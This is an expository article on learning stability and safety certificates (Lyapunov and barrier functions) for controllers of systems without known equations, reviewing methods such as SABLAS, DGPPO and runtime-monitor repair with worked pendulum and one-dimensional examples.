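# Learning Stability and Safety Certificates for Black-Box Systems and Reinforcement-Learning Controllers

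## Certificates, and what learning them takes from a known model

Control theory deals with systems that change over time and that someone can steer, such as a drone, a car or a power grid. An engineer who has designed a controller usually wants to know whether the system settles where it should (stability) and whether it stays out of harmful states (safety). Simulation can check this only for the starting states that someone tries. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state, and if that number changes in the right way at each state of a region, this proves stability or safety for the whole region without computing trajectories.

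The theory is more than a century old, but finding the function has always been the hard part. Since about 2018, researchers have increasingly used neural networks to search for it. The usual method uses the system's equations of motion at nearly every step. This is a problem because the systems for which people want learned controllers often lack usable equations. Examples include somebody else's simulator, a legged robot striking the ground, and a machine that nobody has modelled.

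### Systems, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

A controlled dynamical system has an input $u$ and a state $x$, the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In continuous time, the equations give the state's velocity, $\dot x = f(x,u)$. In discrete time, they give the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t)$. A controller is a rule $u=\pi(x)$, and substituting it into the equations gives a closed-loop system $f_\pi(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$ that depends only on the state.

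The standard picture is the inverted pendulum, a pole hinged at its lower end with a motor at the hinge. Its state is the angle $\theta$ from upright and the angular velocity $\omega$, its input is the motor's torque $u$, and it moves according to

$$\dot\theta=\omega,\qquad \dot\omega=\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta-\frac{b}{m\ell^2}\,\omega+\frac{u}{m\ell^2},$$

with mass $m$, length $\ell$, friction $b$ and gravitational acceleration $g$. Gravity pushes the pole away from upright. If the motor is weak, there are angles past which it cannot win, and the pole falls. The starting states from which a given controller does bring the pole upright make up its region of attraction.

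A Lyapunov function $V$ certifies stability. With the goal at $x=0$, it has to satisfy

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0,\qquad \nabla V(x)\cdot f_\pi(x)<0\qquad\text{for all } x\neq 0 \text{ in a region } D.$$

The product $\nabla V\cdot f_\pi$ is the Lie derivative, the rate at which $V$ changes along the motion. In discrete time the decrease condition becomes $V(f_\pi(x))-V(x)<0$. Like energy in a system with friction, $V$ keeps falling, cannot go below zero, and can stop falling only at the goal. But a trajectory could leave $D$ while $V$ is still falling, and the conditions are not guaranteed outside $D$. The guarantee therefore covers a bounded set of the form $\{V\le c\}$ that lies wholly inside $D$. Leaving this set would require $V$ to rise above $c$, which the decrease condition forbids, so the set is forward invariant (the system never leaves it) and lies in the region of attraction.

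A barrier function $h$ certifies safety. Given a set of starting states and a set of forbidden states, it has to satisfy

$$h\ge 0 \text{ on starting states},\qquad h<0 \text{ on forbidden states},\qquad \nabla h(x)\cdot f_\pi(x)\ge-\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, most often $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$ for some positive $\kappa$. Deep inside the safe set $h$ may fall fast. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge itself, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all, so no trajectory crosses. The discrete-time version is $h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(x_t)$ with $0<\kappa\le1$. Some authors impose a condition only at the edge, where $h$ must then strictly rise. Many also write the function with the opposite sign, which changes nothing of substance.

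A controller can be safe in this sense without following its intended path closely. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained a controller to keep a car within five units of a straight path, and proved that it did. In simulation the car stayed within the limits but well off the path. They had to add terms to the training objective to bring it back.

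A third kind of certificate, the contraction metric, measures the distance between neighbouring trajectories. If that distance shrinks exponentially, the controller can provably track any path the system can physically follow.

Both $V$ and $h$ have a "control" version, which requires only that some admissible input satisfies the decrease condition at each state. Such a function can be used to correct another controller while it runs. If the dynamics are linear in $u$, as the pendulum's are, the condition is a linear constraint on $u$, and a small optimisation at each moment, called a safety filter, finds the permitted input closest to the one proposed.

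### The certificate loss

The sum-of-squares method had long let engineers search for polynomial certificates by convex optimisation when a system's equations were polynomial. It scales poorly, and it fails on common features of machines that no polynomial describes, such as a motor's torque limit. The pendulum in *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) had such a limit. The sum-of-squares certificate, computed as if the limit did not exist, covered only a small part of the true region of attraction.

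Neural networks remove the restriction to polynomials. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, the standard survey of the field, put most of the resulting methods into one template. Write each condition on the certificate as an inequality $c_i(x,V)\le0$, sample $N$ states, and minimise the average violation:

$$L=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\bigl(c_i(x_j,V),\,0\bigr).$$

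This is the certificate loss, whose weights $\lambda_i$ are chosen by trial and error. The data need no labels, because the error can be computed at each sampled state. For the pendulum, Dawson and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a box. Their loss measures the decrease of $V$ both as the exact Lie derivative and as the change in $V$ over a short time step, divided by the length of the step. They included both only to help training. The second form needs only a state and its successor, and methods for black-box systems rely heavily on it.

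Some conditions can be built into the network's architecture instead of the loss. Richards and colleagues set $V(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a network that maps only the zero state, which is the goal, to zero. For any weights, $V$ is then zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease condition remains to be learned and checked.

Everything so far takes the controller as given. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained it together with the certificate. With $w$ for the certificate's parameters and $\psi$ for the controller's, their loss is

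$$L(w,\psi)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl[\max(0,-V_w(x_j))+\max\bigl(0,\nabla V_w(x_j)\cdot f(x_j,\pi_\psi(x_j))\bigr)\Bigr]+V_w(0)^2 .$$

Each gradient step adjusts both $V$ and the controller, so that $V$ and the resulting motion fit each other. The certificate could start from random weights, but Chang and colleagues found good controllers hard to reach from a random start, so they initialised the controller with the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical linear controller computed from the equations linearised around the goal. A further term in the loss can train the controller to imitate an expert controller or maximise a reward as well.

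### Why zero loss proves nothing, and what does

The function $V=0$ everywhere makes the loss above zero and certifies nothing. Adding small positive margins to the loss excludes this case, but the loss still covers only finitely many states, while the conditions must hold at every state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a learned certificate may be invalid, and a low loss does not rule out either with certainty. The chosen network may be too limited to represent any valid certificate, or the loss may leave violations between the samples.

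In the car example, Zhao and colleagues trained on a 256 by 256 grid of states until the loss reached zero on every batch. The certificate trained with zero margins still failed formal verification, but it passed after they retrained it to satisfy the decrease condition by a margin of 0.01. The failure does not necessarily mean that the first certificate violated a condition between grid points, because the solver used piecewise-linear approximations of the network and part of the margin absorbed the approximation error.

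The common remedy is a learner-verifier loop. The learner trains a candidate on the current samples. The verifier then searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state at which some condition fails. If it finds one, that state joins the training set and the learner resumes. If it can show that none exists, the candidate is a certificate. Chang and colleagues gave their verifier the negation of the Lyapunov conditions,

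$$\|x\|^2\ge\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\bigl(V(x)\le0\ \text{ or }\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f_\pi(x)\ge0\bigr),$$

and asked dReal, a solver for logical formulas over real numbers, whether any state satisfies it. The solver's numerical tolerance errs in one direction only. It may return a false counterexample, which costs some extra training, but when it reports that no solution exists, none does.

The term with $\varepsilon$ excludes a small ball around the goal from the check, because both $V$ and its rate of change vanish there and the arithmetic becomes unreliable. For the pendulum, the final value was $\varepsilon=0.04$, which by this formula means a radius of 0.2. Strictly, the proof therefore shows convergence only to a neighbourhood of the upright position, which is usually acceptable in engineering practice.

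On those terms, the pendulum's certificate satisfied its conditions at every other state within distance 6 of the goal, and its region of attraction was about three times as large as LQR's. Learning time rose steeply with difficulty, though. A balancing robot with two links, which has four state variables, took over 200 times as long as the pendulum. For that robot and for a model of a hovering aircraft, the authors also had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver. Dawson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the largest certificate networks such solvers had checked had about 30 neurons.

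In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) drop the learner-verifier loop and compute the loss over whole sets of states. They cut the state space into pieces, discard those where the barrier provably cannot be zero, and compute guaranteed bounds on the barrier's gradient and the dynamics over the rest. The loss penalises the worst value those bounds allow, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. Training succeeded from all ten random starts on each of 13 systems with two to nine dimensions. On one eight-dimensional linear system it took 1.0 seconds on average, against 47.7 for FOSSIL, an established learner-verifier tool that succeeded in eight of its ten runs. FOSSIL was faster on some other systems, most clearly on a two-dimensional one with exponential terms (0.1 seconds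 against 19.0). The simplest network never produced a certificate for that exponential system, so the perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. The method also needs the equations more than any other described so far, because it has to bound $f$ over every remaining piece.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the policy, by trial and error, typically with no knowledge of the dynamics. During training the policy is often random, and $\pi(u\mid x)$ is the probability of taking action $u$ in state $x$. Each action is followed by a reward $r_t$, a number that the designer has defined to be high when things go well. (Control papers often use a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.) Training aims to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and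 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

The value function $J^\pi(x)$ is the expected discounted sum that follows from state $x$ under policy $\pi$. It obeys a consistency equation,

$$J^\pi(x_t)=\mathbb E\bigl[r_t+\gamma J^\pi(x_{t+1})\bigr].$$

A critic is a network that learns to approximate $J^\pi$, or a version of it that also takes the action as an input. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state. The critic's scores then guide changes to the policy.

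One way to make those changes is the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\psi\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr]=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t A_t\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(u_t\mid x_t)\Bigr],$$

where $A_t$ is how much better the action $u_t$ was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. In words: make actions that turned out well more likely. The only derivative on the right is that of the policy itself, so the formula works on a system that nobody can differentiate. The price is noise, and averaging out the noise takes many trials.

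A learned value function is not necessarily a Lyapunov function, although both assign a single number to each state. A critic is trained to predict accurately, and that objective does not force its output to fall, or to rise, at every step.

### Three jobs that the equations do

The first is to supply the Lie derivative. For the pendulum it is

$$\nabla V\cdot f=\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}\,\omega+\frac{\partial V}{\partial\omega}\Bigl(\frac g\ell\sin\theta-\frac{b}{m\ell^2}\,\omega+\frac{u}{m\ell^2}\Bigr),$$

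which anyone with the equations can evaluate at any state and for any torque. Without them the obvious substitute is the difference $(V(x')-V(x))/\Delta t$ between a state $x$ and the state $x'$ observed a moment later. As Dawson and colleagues point out, certificate learning inside reinforcement learning has to estimate the Lie derivative from observed trajectories in this way. The estimate exists only where there are data, and only for the action actually taken. An approximate model $\hat f$ is the other substitute. The true rate of change is then $\nabla V\cdot\hat f+\nabla V\cdot(f-\hat f)$, and the last term is an error that somebody must learn or bound.

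The equations also carry the gradient from the loss back to the controller. By the chain rule, the Lie derivative responds to the controller's parameters as

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\psi}\Bigl[\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi_\psi(x))\Bigr]=\nabla V(x)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial\pi_\psi}{\partial\psi}.$$

The middle factor, $\partial f/\partial u$, comes from the system's dynamics. For the pendulum it is $(0,\,1/m\ell^2)$, because more torque raises the angular acceleration but has no immediate effect on the angle. A recorded transition doesn't include this factor. The next state $x'$ is a stored constant, so the difference $V(x')-V(x)$ can still be used to train $V$, but its derivative with respect to $\psi$ is zero and the controller receives no training signal.

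The verifier has to cover states that nobody sampled. dReal can do this because the formula it receives contains $f$ written out, and the set-based method can because it bounds $f$ over regions. A black box only returns an output for each input it is given, so any conclusion about neighbouring inputs requires an added assumption, usually a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast outputs can change as inputs change. Manganaris and colleagues count not requiring an explicit model among the advantages of certificate methods. This holds for training on trajectories, but the proof still needs either the equations or an assumption that stands in for them.

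### Levels of access

"Black box" covers several situations, and a method that works in one may be useless in the next.

| What the practitioner has | Rate of change of the certificate | Gradient to the controller | States nobody sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Exact, at any state | Exact | A solver or set bounds can cover them |
| Differentiable simulator | From one simulated step | By differentiating the simulator | Need an assumption, or bounds on the simulator's code |
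| Simulator that resets to any state | From one simulated step | Estimates from extra runs | Need an assumption, but any suspect state is open to testing |
| Trajectories only | Only where the system happens to go | Estimates from trials, or a fitted model | Need an assumption, and gaps may stay open |
| Fixed dataset | Only for recorded states and actions | Only through a fitted model or critic | As above, with no new trials |

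A simulator that can be reset to any chosen state lets a learner test a grid of states or check a suspected counterexample. A physical robot can't be reset this way near the edge of its safe region, where the information would matter most. A fixed dataset is harder still to work with, because the controller changes during training. Each recorded next state resulted from the old controller's action, and the learner can't go back to try the new controller's action from the same state.

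### From given controllers to black boxes

Researchers first proposed representing Lyapunov functions with neural networks in the 1990s, and by 2008 they had demonstrated the idea on systems with two and three dimensions. Dawson and colleagues date the revival in robotics to the 2018 work of Richards and colleagues, who took a controller as given and tried to certify as much of its region of attraction as possible. Their procedure starts from a small, already certified set $\{V\le c\}$. It samples states from a somewhat larger set, simulates them forward, and labels as safe those that end up inside the certified set. It then reshapes $V$ to take in the safe states, certifies again, and repeats. On the pendulum, 18 rounds covered most of the true region of attraction.

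This method was already close to black-box by the table's standards. It used only inputs and outputs of the dynamics, at states the authors chose. It certified each set by checking a tightened decrease condition on a grid, using a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between grid points. The missing gradient was not a problem because there was no controller to train.

The joint method of Chang and colleagues, which first appeared in 2019, did train a controller, but it required full use of the system's equations. Zhao and colleagues did the same for barrier functions a year later. They sampled states without simulating anything, which is possible only when the equations give the velocity at every point. *SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022) describes barrier methods as normally limited to systems with known, differentiable dynamics. It introduces a loss that gets a gradient to the controller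 when the simulator provides none. Chang and Gao (2021) had approached the problem through reinforcement learning, with critics that learn to behave like Lyapunov functions.

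## Training on recorded transitions when the simulator gives no gradient

For a black-box system, the finite difference $(h(x')-h(x))/\Delta t$ between a state $x$ and its successor $x'$ approximates the Lie derivative. This estimate has errors, and even an exact value would provide no gradient for training the controller. The SABLAS method of Qin and colleagues therefore takes the value from the real transition and the gradient from an approximate model.

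### Errors in the finite difference

The errors appear even in a system with one state variable $s$. The velocity of $s$ is $1.5s+u$, so $s$ drifts away from zero unless the input $u$ pushes it back. The safe states lie between −1 and 1, and $h=1-s^2$. At $s=0.8$ with $u=-0.5$, the velocity is 0.7 and the exact rate of change of $h$ is $-1.6\times0.7=-1.12$.

Suppose the simulator computes the next state as $s+\dot s\,\Delta t$. With $\Delta t=0.1$, the state moves to 0.87, $h$ falls from 0.36 to 0.2431, and the finite difference is −1.169, which is off by 0.049 because $h$ gets steeper as the state moves outward. The error is proportional to the step, so at $\Delta t=0.01$ it is 0.0049. If the simulator integrated the motion exactly, the error would be about three times as large, because the state also speeds up during the step.

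A general bound on this bias appears in work by Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*:

$$|\text{error}|\le\tfrac12\,\Delta t\,\bigl(C_hL_f+C_fL_h\bigr)\,C_f .$$

Here $C_f$ is the highest speed, $C_h$ is the steepest slope of $h$, and $L_f$ and $L_h$ are Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the gradient of $h$, respectively. Because $C_f$ and $L_f$ describe the dynamics, the user has to assume or estimate them for a black-box system.

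A shorter step reduces the bias but amplifies measurement noise. If each reading of $h$ carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference of two readings has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so the estimated rate has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\Delta t$. For $\sigma=0.001$, that is 0.014 at a step of 0.1, 0.14 at 0.01, and 1.4 at 0.001, where it exceeds the true rate. In this small system, the bias and the noise balance at a step of about 0.054. Qin and colleagues worked only in simulation, where software can read the state exactly. They warn that on a physical robot the noise may dominate and keep training from converging, and they suggest filtering the measurements.

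The bound also assumes that velocities change smoothly, and impacts break that assumption. When a robot's foot lands, its downward speed can drop from 1 metre per second to zero almost instantly. If $h$ depends on that speed with slope 1, the landing changes $h$ by 1 however short the time step. The finite difference is then 10 at $\Delta t=0.1$ and 1,000 at $\Delta t=0.001$, and neither approximates a rate.

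The discrete-time condition $h(x')\ge(1-\kappa)h(x)$ compares two values of $h$ without dividing by the time step. For a system that really moves in steps, the finite difference is exact, and requiring it to be at least $-2h(x)$ with $\Delta t=0.1$ is the same as the discrete-time condition with $\kappa=0.2$. But the guarantee then covers only the sampled instants. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels a metre in 0.1 seconds, so it could clip an obstacle between two safe readings. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, point out the same gap in safety filters that hold one action until the next sample.

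In teams of robots, $h$ can jump without contact because each robot's barrier function usually takes the positions of nearby robots as input, and that input changes abruptly when a new neighbour enters sensing range between two samples. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, argue that an earlier multi-robot method could misjudge its barrier condition for this reason. The follow-up, *GCBF+* (2024), gives each neighbour a weight that should fall smoothly to zero at the edge of sensing range, so that a new neighbour does not make $h$ jump. In its experiments, the network learned such weights without explicit supervision. Both methods train with known equations of motion, so only their handling of the finite difference carries over to black-box systems.

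Random dynamics add an error that no choice of step removes. The condition then usually applies to the expected change in $h$, so the penalty should be zero whenever that expected change satisfies it. Suppose a state satisfies the condition by 0.1 on average, but chance shifts each outcome by 0.5 up or down with equal probability. Half of the recorded transitions then violate the condition by 0.4 and the other half satisfy it, so the average penalty is 0.2 when it should be zero. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $\max(0,z)$ is never less than $\max(0,\bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average of $z$. Averaging many outcomes from the same state before taking the maximum reduces the error, but it requires a simulator that can return to that state.

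### How SABLAS builds its loss

The controller affects the certificate loss only through the penalty $\max(0,-\dot h-\alpha(h))$ for breaking the decrease condition. With $\alpha(h)=2h$ in the example, the barrier function may fall at a rate of at most 0.72 at $s=0.8$. The exact rate of decrease exceeds this limit by 0.40, and the finite-difference estimate exceeds it by 0.449.

One option is to put the finite difference from the recorded transition straight into the penalty. This real-transition loss has the right value, apart from the errors above, but it can train only $h$, because no gradient reaches the controller. Qin and colleagues add that a barrier function trained this way may have no matching safe controller. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (2026) reports a pendulum ablation in which blocking the gradient from certificate to controller cut the certified margin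 from 0.028 to −0.323, though its setting differs because the method computes an exact certificate during training.

Another option is to fit a differentiable nominal model $\hat f$ to data and predict the next state from it,

$$\hat x'=x+\hat f(x,\pi_\psi(x))\,\Delta t .$$

The controller's action now enters through a formula that software can differentiate, but the computed value is only as accurate as the model. If the fitted model in the example is $s+u$, which misses a third of the outward drift, it predicts a next state of 0.83, where $h=0.3111$. The predicted rate is therefore −0.489, which is within the limit of −0.72, so the nominal loss and its gradient are both zero. Training would not correct the controller at this state, even though it breaks the condition there by about 0.45.

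SABLAS combines the two by adding a correction to the prediction:

$$\bar x'=\hat x'+\operatorname{sg}\bigl(x'-\hat x'\bigr).$$

The function $\operatorname{sg}$, for "stop gradient", returns its argument unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when it computes derivatives. (In PyTorch, this operation is `detach`.) The two copies of $\hat x'$ cancel when the program evaluates the loss, so $\bar x'$ equals the real next state. When the program differentiates the loss, only the first copy varies with the controller.

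In the example the correction is 0.04, so $\bar s'=0.83+0.04=0.87$ and the penalty is 0.449, as on the real system. Its derivative with respect to the input is

$$-\frac1{\Delta t}\,\frac{dh}{ds}\Big|_{0.87}\,\frac{\partial\hat s'}{\partial u}=-\frac{1}{0.1}\times(-1.74)\times0.1=1.74 .$$

Gradient descent lowers $u$, which pushes the state back harder. Once $u$ reaches about −0.76, the real transition meets the condition.

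The full loss includes the other barrier conditions and a term that keeps the controller close to a given one that heads for the goal and ignores obstacles. *GCBF+* criticizes such terms because they conflict with the barrier conditions wherever the goal-seeking action is unsafe, so the total loss cannot reach zero and the result depends on their weight. It instead trains the controller to imitate the goal-seeking action after a safety filter has corrected it.

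### Correct value, approximate gradient

Qin and colleagues prove that their loss is differentiable with respect to the controller's parameters and that its value approaches the true one as $\Delta t$ goes to zero. The proof is short, since $\bar x'$ equals $x'$ by construction. Neither statement concerns the accuracy of the gradient. At a state that breaks the condition, the combined loss has the gradient

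$$-\nabla h(x')\cdot\frac{\partial\hat f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial\pi_\psi}{\partial\psi},$$

whereas the correct gradient contains the real system's $\partial f/\partial u$. The authors acknowledge that the gradient is inexact and reply that minimising the loss still helps to satisfy the condition. That holds only if the approximate gradient points in a useful direction. With one input, the model has to get the sign of the input's effect on $h$ right. With several, the model's vector $\nabla h\cdot\partial\hat f/\partial u$ must lie within 90 degrees of the real one, or else a small step makes the violation at that state worse.

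The example above favors the method, because its model is wrong about the drift but exactly right about the effect of the input. If the model is instead $\hat f=s-u$, which has the wrong sign for the input, the prediction becomes 0.93, the correction becomes −0.06, and $\bar s'$ is still 0.87. The penalty is still correct at 0.449, but the gradient is now −1.74. One descent step of size 0.1 moves the input from −0.5 to −0.326, and the violation on the real system grows to 0.755. With the right sign, the same step would have reduced it to 0.149. New data would reveal the larger violation, but the next step would move the input in the same direction unless someone refitted the model.

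A model with a small prediction error can still have the wrong sign for the action's effect. For example, $\hat f=1.5s-1-u$ has the wrong sign on $u$, but it would fit every transition perfectly if every recorded action were −0.5. Data from a single fixed controller can cause the same problem, because the action never varies independently of the state and the fit cannot separate their effects. The nominal model therefore needs data in which different actions are taken in similar states.

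The loss also cannot register an improved controller until new data arrive. On a stored transition $\bar x'$ equals the recorded next state whatever the controller now does. In the example the penalty stays at 0.449 and the gradient at 1.74 even after the input has passed −0.76, where the real violation ends. On fixed data only a change in $h$ can lower this penalty. One possible repair is to compute the correction for the recorded action $u$ instead of the current one:

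$$\bar x'=x'+\bigl[\hat f(x,\pi_\psi(x))-\hat f(x,u)\bigr]\Delta t .$$

This agrees with SABLAS when the data are fresh, and in the example it reaches zero at the right input. However, once the controller has changed, the value again depends partly on the model.

Qin and colleagues instead kept collecting data during training. In each of 2,000 rounds, they ran the current controller for one episode, which averaged about 500 states, and took 100 gradient steps on those states alone. A low learning rate and the pull towards the goal-seeking controller limit how far the controller can overshoot within a round. This schedule needs a system that can be run repeatedly, so SABLAS in its original form is not suited to fixed datasets.

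### The drone and ship experiments

Qin and colleagues tested SABLAS on two simulated tasks. A drone with eight state variables had to make a delivery across a city among 1,024 other drones, and a ship with six state variables had to cross a valley among 32 other ships. Each controller received the states of the eight nearest vehicles. The other vehicles stood still during training and either stood still or moved during testing. Qin and colleagues fitted a linear nominal model of the drone to 10,000 samples and a small neural network model of the ship to 100,000.

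The experiments compared SABLAS with CPO, PPO-Safe and TRPO-Safe, three reinforcement-learning algorithms that maximise reward subject to a limit on expected cost. Over 50 random runs per method, only SABLAS had both a high rate of reaching the goal and a high safety rate, each close to 100 per cent. It used $10^6$ training samples, while each of the others used $10^7$. The other controllers tended to brake when they came near another vehicle, and then ran out of time.

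The safety score is $(a-a_0)/(1-a_0)$, where $a$ is the share of time that the vehicle spends outside the forbidden set and $a_0$ is the same share for the goal-seeking controller. A score of 1 means no violations. But a two-minute run with a 0.6-second collision still has $a=99.5$ per cent, although most people would call that run a failure.

The reinforcement-learning methods also started at a disadvantage. SABLAS had a goal-seeking controller to imitate, while they got a reward equal to the negative distance to the goal. Their cost limit was zero, and *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods with Lagrange multipliers (automatically adjusted penalty weights) often train unstably in that setting. PPO-Safe and TRPO-Safe both use such multipliers. The tenfold saving in samples is therefore good evidence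 for the whole SABLAS method on these two tasks, but it is harder to say how much of the saving comes from the new loss.

The ablation isolates the effect of the loss better. It varied the error of the drone's nominal model and compared training with the combined loss to training with the nominal loss. The combined loss kept the safety rate high even when the error was large, and the nominal loss did worse. In the main experiments, the average velocity error was always below 20 per cent of the average speed. The ablation supports the claim that real transitions correct a wrong value, but it measured the model's error in velocity, while the gradient depends on the model's sensitivity to the input.

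The authors acknowledge that zero training loss does not prove that the certificate conditions hold at unsampled states. Statistical theory can bound how often the conditions fail if the system encounters the same distribution of states in use as in training, but the authors had no bound for a different distribution and considered verification too slow for large networks.

### Independent tests

Yu and colleagues re-examined SABLAS on both of its tasks, using its own code. They trained the drone's controller and barrier function from only 10,000 state samples, a hundredth of the original number, so their results do not contradict the original ones. Over 50 runs, the drone was outside the forbidden set 93.99 per cent of the time, but its barrier function met the decrease condition only 45.38 per cent of the time and therefore proves nothing about the drone's safety. The ship was safe almost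 all the time, but its barrier function also satisfied its conditions far less often. Safe behaviour is thus weak evidence that the accompanying certificate is valid.

Their repair works like a learner-verifier loop but uses test runs instead of a verifier. A monitor checks each run of the controller and flags every state where the vehicle is in the forbidden set or the barrier function violates one of its conditions. Those states become new training data for both networks. The results for the drone were as follows.

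| Version | Flagged states | Time outside the forbidden set | Time with $h\ge0$ | Time decrease condition held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Retrained on forbidden states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Retrained on all flagged states | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Retrained on predicted violations | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

The monitor in the last row also estimates how soon a violation could occur, given a limit on acceleration. Training on certificate violations produced a safer controller than training on collisions alone, with fewer flagged states. A plausible reason is that a barrier function can detect danger before the vehicle reaches it. But after repair the decrease condition still failed about 8 to 9 per cent of the time, and Yu and colleagues claim no guarantee. They recommend starting from a controller that is already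 safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

Yang and Sibai tested SABLAS on much harder inputs, simulated driving videos from the DeepAccident dataset. They used a pretrained vision model to compress each set of camera images into a short vector, which served as the state, so its dynamics were unknown. They then trained safety filters on these states with SABLAS and two other methods, in-distribution barrier functions and discriminating hyperplanes. In-distribution barrier functions also learn a dynamics model but do not correct its predictions with real transitions, while discriminating hyperplanes learn no dynamics model.

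Yang and Sibai tested how well each filter could tell safe actions from unsafe ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation. Across four vision models, SABLAS scored between 52 and 70, in-distribution barrier functions between 71 and 83, and discriminating hyperplanes between 65 and 70. The uncorrected model did better here, the reverse of the ranking in the drone ablation. But the comparison is hardly fair to SABLAS, because Yang and Sibai could not generate new trajectories and so ran only its first round. They also assessed only its barrier function, not the controller it trains.

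In the filters from both barrier methods, the terms of the safety condition that did not involve the action were much larger than the term that did, so whether an action passed depended almost entirely on the state. Yang and Sibai blame inaccurate learned dynamics and note that the dataset contains only one action for each recorded state. The model $1.5s-1-u$ has the same weakness, because data without varied actions give little information about the action's effect.

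### Training without a nominal model

The policy gradient avoids this problem because it needs no derivative of the dynamics. Zhang, So and colleagues used it in DGPPO, a method for teams of robots whose discrete-time dynamics are unknown. Each robot's policy is random during training. When an action leads to a transition that violates the barrier condition, the update makes that action less likely, in proportion to the violation. Otherwise, the update uses the usual reward signal. The barrier function is learned from separate runs without randomness and predicts how close the current policy will come to breaking a constraint.

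In the example, this approach would get the gradient's sign right on average regardless of the assumed dynamics, but with much more noise. If the policy draws inputs around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single-sample estimate has the correct mean, 1.74, and a standard deviation of about 5. Subtracting the average penalty first, a standard technique, reduces the estimate's standard deviation to about 2.5. The SABLAS gradient has no such noise, but it inherits any systematic error in the model.

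Zhang, So and colleagues penalise the average of $\max(0,\text{violation})$, which is zero only if violations have probability zero. Requiring the condition to hold only on average would be too weak, because a large margin in some states can hide violations in others. A single sampled action gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty. Only the policy is random in their problem, so penalising an unlucky draw is appropriate, because the policy should not have given that action any probability. Random dynamics, which they leave to future work, would bring back the difficulty with expected changes.

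DGPPO was tested in seven environments from three simulation engines, mostly with three robots and in one case with five and seven. With the same tuning parameters in every environment, it kept nearly all robots safe for entire runs and had the lowest cost among the methods that did so. Using the constraint itself as the barrier function, instead of a learned one, lowered the safety rate by about 15 per cent in one environment. The separate runs without randomness double the amount of simulation, but replacing them with random runs made both cost and safety worse. The guarantee again requires the barrier condition to hold at every state, which the paper acknowledges is hard to achieve by learning.

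*Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) also removes the certificate function. It trains a network to output $a$ and $b$ in the linear constraint that a safety filter places on the input, $a(x)^\top u\ge b(x)$. The labels come from applying many different inputs from the same state in a simulator, holding each for a time $\Delta t$, and recording whether the system is still inside a set in which it is known to be able to stay. The pendulum experiment used 10,000 states with 300 inputs each, and redrew the data in each of 400 training epochs. This sampling supplies the variety of actions that the driving videos lacked, but it requires a simulator that can reset to any state, and the set must be found beforehand.

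The step $\Delta t$ is a design choice here. In tests with a simulated car, Lavanakul and colleagues compared steps of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. With short steps, the filter intervened late and let the car come closer to the forbidden region. Longer steps made it intervene earlier, but a step that is too long makes the filter too conservative and may leave no permitted input.

A version trained by reinforcement learning does not need the known set. It was tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 16 state variables whose contacts with the ground make it hard to model. The torso had to stay above a certain height. The robot ran about as well with the filtered controller as with an unconstrained one, but it broke the height limit about as often as under a standard reinforcement-learning method with a Lagrange multiplier. The states the filter encountered in use differed from those in training.

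## Proving a certificate without the equations

To cover the states between samples, most proofs for black-box systems assume a Lipschitz constant. Suppose that a quantity $c(x)$ has to stay at or below zero throughout a region, that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that no state in the region lies farther than $\delta$ from a sample. Then every state satisfies

$$c(x)\le\max_i c(x_i)+L\,\delta ,$$

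and if the right-hand side is at most zero, the condition holds everywhere. For example, if the worst sampled value is −0.3 and $L=20$, samples within 0.015 of every state complete the proof.

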